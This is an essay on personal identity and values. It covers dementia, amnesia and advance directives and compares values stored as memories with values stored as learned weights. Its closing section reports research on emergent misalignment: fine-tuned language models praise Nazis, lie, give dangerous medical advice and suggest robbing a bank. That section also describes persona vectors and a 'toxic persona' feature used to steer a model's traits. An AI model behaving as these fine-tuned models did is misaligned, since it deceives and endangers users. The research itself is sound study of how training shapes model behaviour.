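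Starmans and Bloom answered in *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?* They accept that people see moral decline as a bigger change than moral improvement, and that this may be because people believe the true self is good. But they argue that a bigger change is still a change in one person. Bob can lose his kindness and still exist, even if kindness was the most important thing about him. People also say "I'm just not myself today" without meaning it literally.

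In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues tested what people mean when they call someone a different person. They told 268 people a version of Gage's story in which either a kind man became cruel or a cruel man became kind. As in an earlier experiment by Kevin Tobia, participants were more inclined to call Gage a different person if he had become cruel. On a scale from 1 (the same person) to 7 (a different person), the average was 3.32 when he became cruel and 2.65 when he became kind. But when asked how many people the story described, not counting the doctors and two men arguing about the case, 92 per cent answered "one" when Gage became cruel and 93 per cent when he became kind.

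In a second experiment, people read about Jim, whose surgeons replaced damaged parts of his brain. They agreed less that he was "still Jim" if he had lost his memories or his moral conscience than if he was unchanged. The difference between the two losses was not statistically reliable. In every version, at least 86 per cent counted Jim before and after surgery as one person, and 93 per cent did so when he had no conscience.

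Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) reasoned in *The moral self and moral duties* that people have special duties to their mother because of who she is. Those duties should therefore weaken if a moral change makes her someone else, but not if it only makes her less similar to her old self.

In one study, participants imagined that a scientist had exchanged the brains of a stranger and someone they loved. Both patients then needed an injection to survive, but there was enough for only one. When both had lost their moral conscience, 23 per cent of participants chose to save neither, compared with 5 per cent when both had lost their memories and 7 per cent when neither had changed psychologically. In a second study, participants decided which patient to care for at home. Thirty-two per cent chose neither after the loss of conscience and 28 per cent after the loss of memory, a difference that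 could easily be due to chance. Ratings of identity did not differ reliably either.

Even the first result can be explained without supposing that the patient has become a new person. In the story, patients who had lost their conscience showed no reaction to threats to torture people they used to care about. Many people would hesitate to save anyone like that. Similarly, a woman may feel that she no longer owes anything to a violent brother without doubting that he is her brother.

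As a compromise, Joshua Knobe suggests in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* that "same person" may have two senses. It would be absurd for a bank to refuse Gage his own money because he had become cruel, so everyone agrees that he is still Gage in the first sense. The second sense depends on the values people see as central to someone. This would explain why relatives can say that a patient has gone while they fill in forms under his name.

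Starmans and Bloom make the stronger argument about numerical identity. The wife of one patient with frontotemporal dementia, whom Strohminger and Nichols quote, said, "It is as if a different person has crawled into [his] skin", and her "as if" suggests that she did not mean this literally. But De Freitas and colleagues are probably right that such remarks express more than a long list of differences, because relatives treat some traits as far more important than others.

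### What relatives' judgements show about where the brain keeps values

Relatives' judgements are useful evidence that a patient's character has changed, but much less useful for finding out whether the brain stores values as memories of events.

The coefficient of −0.03 for amnesia is from a comparison of patients with the same amount of moral change, so it isn't evidence that people keep their values when they lose their memories. If memory loss did destroy values, and patients seemed like strangers only for that reason, amnesia would change perceived identity entirely through moral change. The coefficient for amnesia would then still be about zero once the model took moral change into account.

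A better test would check whether patients with worse amnesia had changed more morally. Strohminger and Nichols have made their data public, so another researcher could run it. The answer would still depend on relatives' ratings, and a disease that impairs memory often also damages parts of the brain not involved in memory.

Comparing the diseases is somewhat more helpful. Patients with Alzheimer's disease usually have worse memory than those with frontotemporal dementia, but their relatives reported less change in identity. This agrees with the evidence from criminal behaviour that memory loss is not the main cause of the moral changes in frontotemporal dementia. The identity ratings are not independent of the moral ratings, though, because the same relatives provided both.

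A patient can also seem like someone else when his values have not changed. Aphasia had a small effect in the combined model. A woman who can't find her words may love her husband as much as ever while he feels he is losing her. A real change of values may also go unnoticed, or even make someone seem more himself, if his family approves of it. According to Tobia's *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, changes for the better seem to preserve identity more than changes for the worse.

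When Miller's businessman became more tolerant, a wife who had found him too strict might have thought his true self had emerged, while a wife who shared his puritan views might have thought she had lost him. His values would have changed by the same amount in both cases, so the wives' ratings would differ only because their own values did.

### What it takes to go on holding a value

Families also have to decide whether to follow a patient's current wishes or the ones he had before he fell ill. Philosophers often discuss this using the example of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the medical student Andrew Firlik got to know. *Advance Directives*, a paper on decisions for people with dementia, describes how she painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in what seemed to be random order. Firlik called her "one of the happiest people I have known" (quoted in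 Bae 2018, *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*).

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that a woman named Margo had, while she was well, signed an advance directive, a document with instructions for her future care. It told doctors to give her only palliative treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she has since developed dementia and catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

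Dworkin (1986) had already pointed out that we can consider such a patient as she is now or consider her whole life, of which dementia is the last stage. He gave priority to the whole life, and in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* he held that she remains the same person throughout. His case for following the directive depends on this, because if dementia had replaced Margo with a new person, the directive to let that person die would have been written by someone else.

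One of Dworkin's arguments is about what is good for Margo. Besides wanting pleasant experiences, people have what he called critical interests, which come from their convictions about what makes a life good. A scholar may want her life not to end in confusion, even if she would be cheerful while confused. Dworkin thought that people with serious dementia can no longer form critical interests, because they have lost their sense of their life as a whole. He concluded that the interests they formed earlier still determine what is good for them.

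Dworkin's other argument concerns autonomy, which he defined as the ability to act from "genuine preference or character or conviction or a sense of self". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, he thought that a patient loses authority over her life only when she has lost the capacity for autonomy altogether, not as soon as medical decisions become too complicated for her. After that, the choices she made while she had the capacity take precedence over what she seems to want now.

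In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) objected that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten death if the patient can still enjoy her life and take part in it. The objection is appealing because the present Margo is the one who would lose her painting and her novel, and she no longer minds having dementia. Dworkin could reply that people reasonably care about many things they will never experience, such as what happens to their children after they die. Even so, a doctor needs a very good reason to withhold antibiotics from a happy woman, and an opinion she no longer holds or understands may not be enough.

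In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepts much of Dworkin's reasoning but denies that patients with Alzheimer's disease lose the ability to form critical interests. She also divides his idea of autonomy into the ability to value something and the ability to put that value into practice. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still believe that helping others is good but be too confused to work out how to help anyone. In Jaworska's view, the ability to value is enough to give the woman's present wishes authority, and whoever makes decisions for her should help her act on them.

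Jaworska argues that a person can value something without grasping her life as a whole. A patient may care about her family without being able to say how they fit with her career or her childhood. This is plausible, since healthy people seldom review their lives before deciding that a friend needs help. But a value must be more than a craving. A smoker can want a cigarette and wish she didn't, whereas a mother who loves her son would usually be horrified to think she might stop caring about him. So whether Jaworska's argument would help Margo depends on whether her painting matters to her in this way or merely keeps her content.

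### The three views applied to K.C. and the businessman

Suppose that before his motorcycle accident, K.C. had signed a statement refusing life-saving treatment if he ever lost his memory for good. A young man who loved parties and danger might well have signed one. Years after the accident, he develops a serious but curable infection.

K.C. was probably still autonomous by Dworkin's definition. He had steady tastes, knew his own traits and was willing to wait for a larger reward, so his present wishes should count for more than the statement. Dworkin's requirement that people have a sense of their life as a whole is harder to apply, because K.C. knew his life only as facts. He met the requirement if knowing those facts is enough.

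Dresser would have an easier decision, because K.C. took part in family life and research for decades. Jaworska would require only that he value something, and he seems to have valued his future, even though he needed reminding of his plans. On all three views, the doctors should probably treat him, even though he had lost nearly everything that Locke thought makes someone the same person.

Miller's businessman is a harder case. Suppose that while he was well, he had asked his family to stop him from having affairs if he ever developed dementia. Now he has bvFTD, thinks his old views on sex were narrow-minded, and wants to be left alone.

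The patient can still act on what he believes, so whether he is autonomous in Dworkin's sense depends on what counts as a "genuine" conviction. If a conviction must agree with a person's earlier character to be genuine, his new views don't count, but neither do those of a healthy man who has changed his mind. If sincerity is enough, his new views have authority and his family should ignore the earlier request. Dresser's objection helps little here, because it concerns directives that would end a life the patient enjoys. His enjoyment matters to some extent, but so does the harm to his wife.

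Jaworska's argument works best for patients who have kept some of their old values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the values that remain in Alzheimer's disease are typically a reduced set of the original ones. But some of the businessman's values were new, and his disease had probably produced them. If the ability to value is all that matters, these new values should have the same authority as those he had held for decades. One could accept this, since wars and love affairs also change people's values, and we usually respect the new values without asking what caused them. This reasoning is less convincing if the disease has also weakened his ability to notice that he is hurting his family.

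*Advance Directives* proposes asking which choices are authentic, meaning that the person does not feel alienated from them. This test would help with a patient who steals and hates doing it. It gives no clear answer for the businessman, who would probably approve of his new views even though they would have appalled him before he changed.

The help that Jaworska wants carers to give also depends on what the patient has lost. If an amnesic man loves his daughter but forgets to phone her, his wife can dial the number and tell him what the daughter has been doing. The wife of a man with bvFTD who no longer cares about his daughter can do the same, but he may have a polite conversation without wanting to know how his daughter is.

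## Values as stored records or as learned weights

An amnesic man may still love his daughter even if his wife has to remind him to phone her. If he does, his brain has kept that love in some form that survived the loss of nearly all his memories of her childhood.

On the record model, the brain stores memories of events, and a person computes a value each time from the memories she retrieves. Suppose a woman helps an elderly neighbour with his shopping every Saturday. When he rings to ask whether she is coming, she might remember how pleased he was on earlier visits and work out from this how much she wants to go.

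She might instead rely on something she knows about herself or the world, such as "I look after my neighbours" or "old people shouldn't be left alone". In this statement model, semantic memory stores values as general claims, which people can repeat without remembering how they came to believe them.

Or she may find herself reaching for the car keys. On the weights model, every visit slightly changed the strength of some connections in her brain, so hearing his voice now makes her want to go. These learned weights combine the effects of many experiences without storing each one separately.

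Most people probably use all three. But if someone kept a value in only one of these forms, each disease should affect it differently.

| How the brain keeps the value | Dense amnesia | bvFTD with good memory | Early semantic variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved episodes | Lost with the episodes | Kept | Kept |
| General statements | Kept | Kept while general knowledge lasts | Lost as concepts go |
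| Learned weights | Kept, and still open to change | Lost if the disease reaches the circuits that hold or use them | Kept unless the disease reaches those circuits |

K.C. is a serious problem for the record model, because he could not recall a single episode from his life but was polite and cooperative for decades. The weights model is harder to refute, partly because two of its three predictions depend on where the damage is. A researcher who doesn't say in advance which circuits hold kindness could make the model fit almost any patient.

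### A worked example

Researchers who study learning from reward often describe gradual learning with one rule:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the strength of the woman's wish to help her neighbour, and the arrow means that the new V replaces the old one. The outcome of the latest visit, r, is 1 if it went well and 0 if it went badly. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the gap between r and V each visit closes.

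Let α be 0.2 and let V start at 0. The first good visit raises V to 0.2. The second closes a fifth of the remaining gap and raises V to 0.36. After ten good visits, V is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89.

If a brain injury erases her memories of all ten visits, V stays at 0.89 because the rule doesn't reuse old outcomes. A disease might instead cut V to 30 per cent of its strength, or 0.27, even though she can still describe every visit.

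Her attitude can also change after the memories have gone. Suppose the neighbour shouts at her on the next five Saturdays, and she forgets each visit by the evening. V falls from 0.89 to 0.29, and she is now reluctant to go but can't say why, much as Boswell avoided the unpleasant member of staff without knowing that he had met her.

Reasons are useful partly because they let people correct themselves. Suppose it turns out that the neighbour shouted because of an infection that has since cleared up. If the woman remembers the five visits when he shouted, she can discount them and judge him by the ten good ones. If she has only V, she will need nine more good visits to bring it back to 0.89. She can't work out from V what to discount, since two good visits followed by one bad one would also have left it at 0.29.

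The rule describes liking better than it describes moral concern. A kind woman might keep visiting a man who shouts at her because she cares whether he eats. The rule could allow for this if r measured whether the visit helped him rather than whether she enjoyed it. But r would then affect her only if she already cared about helping him, and the rule doesn't explain where that concern came from. It explains how experience could attach an existing concern to a particular neighbour, and the experiments on amnesic patients don't show more than that either.

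### Fast and slow learning

A low learning rate limits how much one chance bad visit changes V. With α at 0.2, a bad visit lowers V from 0.89 to 0.71, but with α at 0.02 it lowers V only to 0.87. But someone who learns this slowly will take many visits to notice a real change, and she needs to learn some things, such as which dog bites, the first time.

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that the brain handles this conflict with two systems. The hippocampus changes its synapses, the junctions between neurons, quickly enough to store a particular event. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes only slightly with each experience, but over many repetitions these changes add up to skills and general knowledge, such as the fact that giraffes have long necks.

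The argument that the cortex learns slowly comes from computer simulations of networks that learn by adjusting their connections. Learning one new item quickly requires large changes to these connections, which can destroy what the network already knows. This problem is called catastrophic interference. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) gives the example of an animal that meets a lion at a watering hole. The animal should learn to avoid the place after one encounter, but quickly adding the lion to the network that holds its knowledge of other animals could erase some of what it knew about the harmless ones.

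The hippocampus avoids this through pattern separation, giving each event its own pattern of active neurons even when two events are very similar. Later, part of the pattern can reactivate the rest, so seeing the watering hole brings back the memory of the lion. The cortex uses overlapping patterns, which makes it better at generalising from one animal to another but worse at keeping two encounters apart.

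The two systems interact through replay. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus reactivates recent events, and each reactivation changes the cortex a little. Mixing new events with older ones lets the cortex learn the new ones without overwriting older memories. Most of the direct evidence comes from rodents, in which the hippocampus replays a route about 20 times faster than the animal ran it. Disrupting the bursts of activity that carry the replay impairs rats' long-term memory.

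Brain lesion experiments also support the transfer. In one that McClelland and colleagues discuss, Kim and Fanselow gave rats electric shocks paired with a tone. Rats that lost the hippocampus within a day no longer feared the place where they had been shocked, while rats that lost it weeks later still did. Simple decay can't explain why the older memory survived better. The rats still feared the tone no matter when they had the operation, so some learned reactions apparently don't depend on the hippocampus even at first.

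If values develop in this way, much of H.M.'s character would already have been in his cortex at 27. The theory is less well supported for old memories of particular events. McClelland and colleagues described H.M.'s memory of the distant past as apparently spared, but later tests contradicted this. Perhaps, through replay, the cortex learns what many events had in common, which would be enough for a value, but not how it felt to live through any one of them.

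Replay could also make an unusual event count for more. Kumaran and colleagues imagine a child who knows many friendly dogs and then meets a frightening one. The hippocampus may replay the frightening encounter more often than the friendly ones, so that the friendly ones don't outweigh it. If each replay counts as a new outcome in the rule, one bad visit replayed five times would lower V from 0.89 to 0.29, as five bad visits would. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that this process runs out of control in post-traumatic stress disorder.

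A person without a working hippocampus should then keep her old values and still adjust them through repeated experience, but a single betrayal or act of generosity should have less lasting effect on her. The Korsakoff patients' mild opinions of the good man and the bad man fit this prediction, but nobody has tested it directly.

Later experiments showed that the cortex sometimes learns fast, which forced a change in the theory. Rats took several weeks to learn where in an arena to look for food after tasting each of six flavours. They then learned two new pairs of flavour and place in the same arena after one exposure to each, and still remembered them after surgeons removed the hippocampus two days later. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the cortex learns slowly only when new information conflicts with what it already holds.

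This would help explain why someone who already hates cruelty can come to oppose a new form of it in one evening, but may take years to care about something that never bothered her. Amnesic patients are probably less able to learn this way, because even this rapid learning seems to need the hippocampus at the start. Rats that lost the hippocampus just before they tasted the new flavours learned the new pairs very poorly.

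### Choosing from single events

The record model works best when a person has little experience to average. Gershman and Daw (2016), in *Reinforcement learning and episodic memory in humans and animals*, point out that laboratory studies of reward learning use simple tasks in which the same few options usually recur. In ordinary life, the exact situation may never repeat. They argue that people can cope with this by consulting memories of individual events.

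Suppose the elderly neighbour asks the woman to drive him to see a brother he hasn't spoken to for years. She has never done this, so she has no V for it. But she once drove her aunt to a family reunion that ended in a row (r = 0), and she remembers two pleasant shopping trips with the neighbour (r = 1 each). She could weight each memory by its similarity to the new situation, say 0.8 for the reunion and 0.2 for each shopping trip. The estimate is then

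(0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1) / (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.33

A plain average of the three events would be 0.67. Next week, if he asks for a lift to the supermarket, she can weight the same memories differently and be much more optimistic. She couldn't do this with a single stored number, because it already combines the events.

There is good evidence that healthy people use both methods. In *Uncertainty alters the balance between incremental learning and episodic memory*, Nicholas, Daw and Shohamy (2022) studied choices that people could base on what they had gradually learned about an option or on their memory of one particular outcome. People relied more on single events when gradual learning left them less certain. In *One shot reinforcement learning decisions engage hippocampus*, Iyer (2025) links choices based on one past event to the hippocampus, as expected under the record model.

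*An Episodic Memory Model Can Account for Reinforcement Learning in Humans* presents a model that uses only episodic memory. With suitable settings, the model reproduced people's choices in two tasks that researchers usually explain by a mixture of learning processes. The paper suggests that people may instead learn through a single process based on memory. This is the strongest version of the record model, and amnesia is a good reason to doubt it. Boswell learned whom to approach although he could not recall any episode, so he must have had some other way to learn. A model flexible enough to imitate several theories can also fit people's choices without working as their brains do.

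A choice based on one past event doesn't always require a record of it either. In *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making*, participants had to take several steps to reach a goal. After reaching it once, they repeated the correct action two steps before the goal 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The simplest learning rules can't explain this, because they would strengthen only the last step before the reward. A rule can explain it if it includes an eligibility trace, a temporary mark on recent actions that lets one reward strengthen all of them. The trace is a kind of memory, but it can fade once those actions have been strengthened. Even the rule in the worked example raises V from 0 to 0.2 after one good visit, enough for the woman to prefer this neighbour to one she has never helped.

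Records and weights may matter at different stages of learning. *Why might animals remember?* compares three computer programs that learned from reward. The one that acted directly on stored episodes learned fastest but explored less and tended to settle for a mediocre strategy. One that trained itself gradually through replay did better in the long run. In animals, according to *Forgetting Enhances Episodic Control With Structured Memories*, repeated training moves control of behaviour from the hippocampus to the striatum, which is involved in habits.

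Someone might therefore start helping a neighbour because she remembers one moving conversation, and still be helping ten years later out of a settled disposition. By middle age, a person has spent decades practising most of the values that make up her character. The record model is more plausible for new and unusual decisions than for these long-practised values.

### The hippocampus and close decisions

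Choosing between old preferences can still require the hippocampus when they conflict. *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions* (Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues, 2019) studied this with snacks. Thirty healthy young people first bid in an auction that measured how much they wanted each snack. They then chose one snack from each of 150 pairs while a scanner recorded their brain activity. For comparison, they also judged whether a cloud of flickering dots was more blue or more yellow.

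People took longer over both tasks when the options were closer. The usual explanation is that they collect evidence until they have enough to decide. With the dots, the evidence is on the screen. But the picture of a chocolate bar doesn't change, so any further evidence about whether to have it must come from the person's own mind. Activity in the hippocampus rose with the time people spent choosing a food, more than it did with the time they spent on the dots. The effect appeared in parts of the hippocampus that were also active when the same people recognised objects they had seen before.

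Brain activity alone can't establish that people need the hippocampus to choose, so Bakkour and colleagues gave similar tasks to six amnesic patients and 14 healthy people. The patients were as fast and accurate as the others on the dot task. They took almost twice as long to choose between foods, and their choices matched the values they had given the foods earlier less closely, though they still mostly chose what they had said they liked.

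The record model alone cannot easily explain this result. If the patients had to work out how much they liked crisps by remembering times they had eaten them, they should have chosen more or less at random. Bakkour and colleagues suggest that the patients used a coarser sense of value after trying and failing to compare the options in more detail. People may, then, have lasting preferences and use the hippocampus to refine them when a choice is close.

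The noisy choices have another possible explanation. Healthy people may remember what they bid for each food and choose accordingly, to be consistent and save effort. Amnesic patients would have to consider each food afresh, which would make them slower and less consistent even if they valued the foods as precisely as anyone else. Researchers could test this by keeping healthy people from remembering their bids, for example by waiting several months between the auction and the choices. The patients' damage also extended beyond the hippocampus and had causes ranging from a stroke to encephalitis.

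Moral choices can be close too. An amnesic father might easily decide between helping his daughter and watching television, but take a long time to decide between her concert and a friend's funeral, and then choose differently if someone asked him again the next day. His family could mistake this for not caring, but slow choices are at least a sign that he is trying to decide. Bakkour and colleagues note that patients with vmPFC damage also choose inconsistently between things they value but don't slow down in this way.

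### Separable records and pooled dispositions

Calling the contrast "records or weights" is misleading, because the brain also stores episodes in connections. According to McClelland and colleagues, a person remembers a family reunion because the event strengthened synapses in her hippocampus. Her memory of the reunion is therefore a set of weights, like her fondness for her aunt.

The difference is whether she can use one event separately from the others. The brain has kept a separable record if she can recall the reunion without the shopping trips, and if damage could in principle remove one memory and leave the rest. The events have formed a pooled disposition if they all changed the same connections and nobody could now remove the effect of the third visit. V in the worked example is completely pooled.

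Real brains fall somewhere in between. Neurons in the hippocampus can respond to features shared by many events, such as a famous person's face, and Kumaran and colleagues think that the hippocampus can activate several records at once to draw a conclusion from all of them. They describe a continuum of tasks that rely on the two systems to different degrees. Damage to the hippocampus should then weaken some values more than others. It might have little effect on an old habit of honesty but seriously weaken a resolution made last month after a friend's death.

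By the time Corkin knew H.M., his kindness can't have depended much on events he could recall individually. That doesn't mean values have nothing to do with memory, since in the weights model values are also a kind of memory, produced by past experience.

### Damage to a value or to its use

In the worked example, a disease cut V from 0.89 to 0.27, which is 30 per cent of its original strength. The woman would behave in exactly the same way if V stayed at 0.89 but only 30 per cent of its strength reached the circuits that control behaviour. When a patient with bvFTD no longer shows any care for his family, we can't tell from his behaviour alone whether the disease has destroyed the value or blocked its influence.

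Further experience could show whether the disease reduced V itself or V's influence on the woman's behaviour. Suppose she has five more good visits and her ability to learn is intact. If the disease reduced V itself, V should rise from 0.27 to 0.76, and she should become noticeably keener to help. If it reduced V's influence, V will rise from 0.89 to 0.96, but its effect on her behaviour will only rise from 0.27 to 0.29. In practice, bvFTD also damages brain areas involved in learning from reward and keeps getting worse, so a patient who doesn't improve could have either problem.

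A value that sometimes returns would be easier to interpret. Suppose a man ignores his grandson for months, then comforts him tenderly when the boy falls. The disease can't have erased everything behind his old concern. He may still have lost most of it, since a crying child can move people who have no particular attachment to him. The evidence that the man's attachment survived would be stronger if he responded to his grandson and not to other children.

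The distinction between a lost value and an inaccessible one is also less clear in the cortex. McClelland and colleagues assume that cortical knowledge is "embedded in the very neural circuits that carry out the tasks" that use it. If so, damage to the circuit that makes a man respond to his wife's distress destroys part of the value. But a value as broad as kindness must involve several circuits, for noticing distress, being moved by it and choosing what to do. Disease could cut the links between these circuits and leave each one working.

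Patients with vmPFC damage illustrate how hard this is to settle. According to McCormick and colleagues, these patients' skin conductance hardly changed during the Iowa Gambling Task, while patients with hippocampal damage responded more than usual. The vmPFC patients may no longer have valued the money, or may have valued it without the usual bodily reaction. In *Remembering to choose the future*, a commentary on Bakkour's study, Fellows (2019) notes that researchers are still unsure which brain regions take part in choices and what information each one encodes.

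People whose vmPFC was damaged in adulthood still reject simple selfish acts in written scenarios, so part of a value may survive elsewhere in the brain. But those judgments could come from general knowledge of what is wrong.

The weights model is consistent with bvFTD if the disease causes damage somewhere along the path from past experience to present conduct, even if the weights survive. The disease is therefore weaker evidence about where the brain keeps values than it first appears. This doesn't support the record model. If a patient's values depended on his memories of his family, it would still be hard to explain why he remembers them well but ignores them, unless the disease also blocked his use of those memories.

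### General statements or weights

Amnesia is good evidence against the record model, but it doesn't show whether values are stored as statements or as weights. On either view an amnesic patient should keep his values, because dense amnesia usually spares general knowledge. Statements and weights may also form in the same way. On the theory of complementary learning systems, semantic memory is also pooled across many occasions, so a woman could learn that promises matter just as she learned that giraffes have long necks, and forget the occasions on which she learned it.

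The remaining difference is what a person can do with the pooled learning. She can express a statement, apply it to a case she has never met and use it in an argument. The woman who believes that old people shouldn't be left alone can conclude that she ought to visit a neighbour she dislikes. A weight affects what she feels and does in relevant situations, but she may be unable to put it into words. She may even sincerely deny it, as when someone who thinks of herself as unsentimental can't throw away her father's coat.

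Boswell could not learn new facts, so his preference for the pleasant member of staff is some evidence that weights can work without statements. Some patients with bvFTD can explain why theft is wrong but don't mind stealing, which is evidence that statements can survive without the concern that normally goes with them. A defender of the statement model could reply that these patients have kept the public rule, "people shouldn't steal", and lost a more personal one, such as "I couldn't do that to someone". But if the personal statement counts only when it moves the person, the statement model now includes the main feature of the weights model.

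The semantic variant ought to provide the best test, because it destroys concepts while recent events remain fairly easy to recall. If people stored loyalty as a statement, a patient should become less loyal as he loses the concept. However, the disease can also damage areas involved in emotion, so a patient who has become cold might have lost the feeling rather than the concept. Failure on tests of social words is also inconclusive, since a patient may no longer understand the word "loyal" and still visit his brother in hospital every afternoon.

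A fairer study would measure concepts and conduct separately in the same patients over several years. Researchers could use pictures and short films to test what patients understand about loyalty, and ask relatives to keep a diary of what the patients do for other people. The results would favour the statement model if patients stopped visiting their brothers at about the time they stopped understanding the films, while patients with similar damage to the emotional areas but a better grasp of the concepts kept visiting.

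## Memory, weights and values in language models

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Researchers can delete all the text it has recently processed without changing the weights of its connections, or change the weights without giving it new text. A neurologist can't similarly erase a patient's memories and leave the rest of his brain untouched to see what happens to his values. A model's "values" here are only its lasting tendencies to answer and act in certain ways, whether or not it can care about anything.

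### What a conversation leaves behind

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine the strength of the connections in its neural network. Developers set them by training the model on a huge amount of text, then training it further to behave as a helpful assistant. When someone uses the model, it also works from its context window, which holds the conversation so far and usually standing instructions from the operator. Many operators add an external memory, a store of notes from earlier work. A program copies relevant notes into the context window, so they affect the model only as text it processes again.

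Suppose a woman spends an evening telling a model about her divorce. When she starts a new conversation the next day, none of what she said is in the context window unless the operator has saved notes. The weights haven't changed, so the model has the same general knowledge and usual manner. But if the operator kept the transcript and later trained the model on it, the training could change the weights slightly, and that change would remain even if the operator deleted the transcript.

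Language models are a little like people with dense amnesia, since their knowledge and manner outlast the events that shaped them. *Long-Term Memory-Guided Enhancement for Target Perception in Audio-Language Models* (2026) reviews both studies of amnesic patients who could still learn skills and methods of giving language models external memory, though it doesn't call the models amnesic. The likeness is limited, because an amnesic patient's brain goes on changing. Boswell came to prefer the pleasant member of staff after meetings he could not recall, but a model with fixed weights and no notes would treat her the same on the fifth day as on the first.

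### Changing the weights

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them about it (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). After this training, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

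As a control, Betley's group trained models on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. They found no such change, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. But Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational examples did give misaligned answers when the test questions also mentioned an educational purpose.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the original result and extended it to bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Models trained on incorrect answers became misaligned, but those trained on correct answers to the same kinds of question did not. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested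 robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

The size of the effect varies widely. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a small model on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, after which 39 to 51 per cent of its answers to other questions were misaligned. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a consistent effect in only two of 12 open models. It also reports that models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so developers could often avoid the problem by stopping training early.

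### Whether knowledge and skill survived

A fine-tuned model would resemble the bvFTD patients who still remember well only if its abilities survived the training that changed its conduct.

In the first experiment, Betley's misaligned models scored 47.4 per cent on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. They had scored higher before the training, which may have removed some of their knowledge or made them more likely to produce falsehoods despite it.

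Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated the two possibilities better in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They trained two models on answers written in the style of an evil character, and other copies of those models on answers that were merely incorrect. They then tested all of them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Training on the evil character's answers made the models malicious but hardly changed their scores, while training on incorrect answers lowered the scores but produced almost no malice.

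This is close to a double dissociation between character and knowledge, although the evil examples taught malice quite directly. The models showed almost no malice after incorrect advice, which conflicts with the results of Wang and colleagues. This may be because the models in this study were much smaller than GPT-4o or because the two groups graded answers differently.

The broadest test is in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on questions outside the subject of the training. Their score is

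Δ = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

where r₀ is the share of bad answers before the training and r₁ is the share afterwards. If a model goes from 20 to 44 per cent, for example, Δ is 0.24 / 0.80, or 0.30, which means that it has moved 30 per cent of the way to the worst possible result. Domingues and colleagues also tested science knowledge, arithmetic problems and the ability to follow instructions, and they checked how many answers were coherent.

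| Model | Misalignment (Δ) | Change in ability (percentage points) | Change in coherent answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
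| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Llama-3.3-70B is a fairly good example of a model whose conduct changed while its ability was preserved. Ministral-3-14B is a poor example because it also lost skill, which may explain part of its high score. Models trained on good answers to the same questions hardly changed, so disturbing the weights through fine-tuning was not enough by itself to cause the change.

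However, six of the eight models gave far fewer coherent answers, a fault that a multiple-choice exam would miss. Domingues and colleagues left incoherent answers out of the misalignment score, so the answers counted as misaligned were at least intelligible. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports a similar mixture of preserved and impaired abilities in a model trained to contradict what it had previously learned about Brexit or a German cannabis law. The model's MMLU score stayed within about a point of the original, but it scored five to eight points lower on following instructions than a model trained on the truth.

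The two most recent models in the table barely changed. For Qwen3.8-27B, this may be because the fine-tuning method altered the attention connections in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. These results are not enough to conclude that newer models have more stable values.

### Directions that correspond to traits

Researchers have also found traces of character in the activity inside models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes a method called persona vectors. A researcher collects a model's internal activity while it gives answers that show a trait, such as flattery, and while it gives answers that don't. The persona vector v is the difference between the two averages. The researcher can then change the activity h at each step by the rule

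h ← h + αv

where a positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this can correct an unwanted change in character without further training.

Wang and colleagues found a comparable direction in GPT-4o by looking for internal features that became more active after the bad training. They called the most influential one the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues strengthened a single feature in normal models and got up to 62 per cent misaligned answers. When they searched a million web documents for the source of such features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

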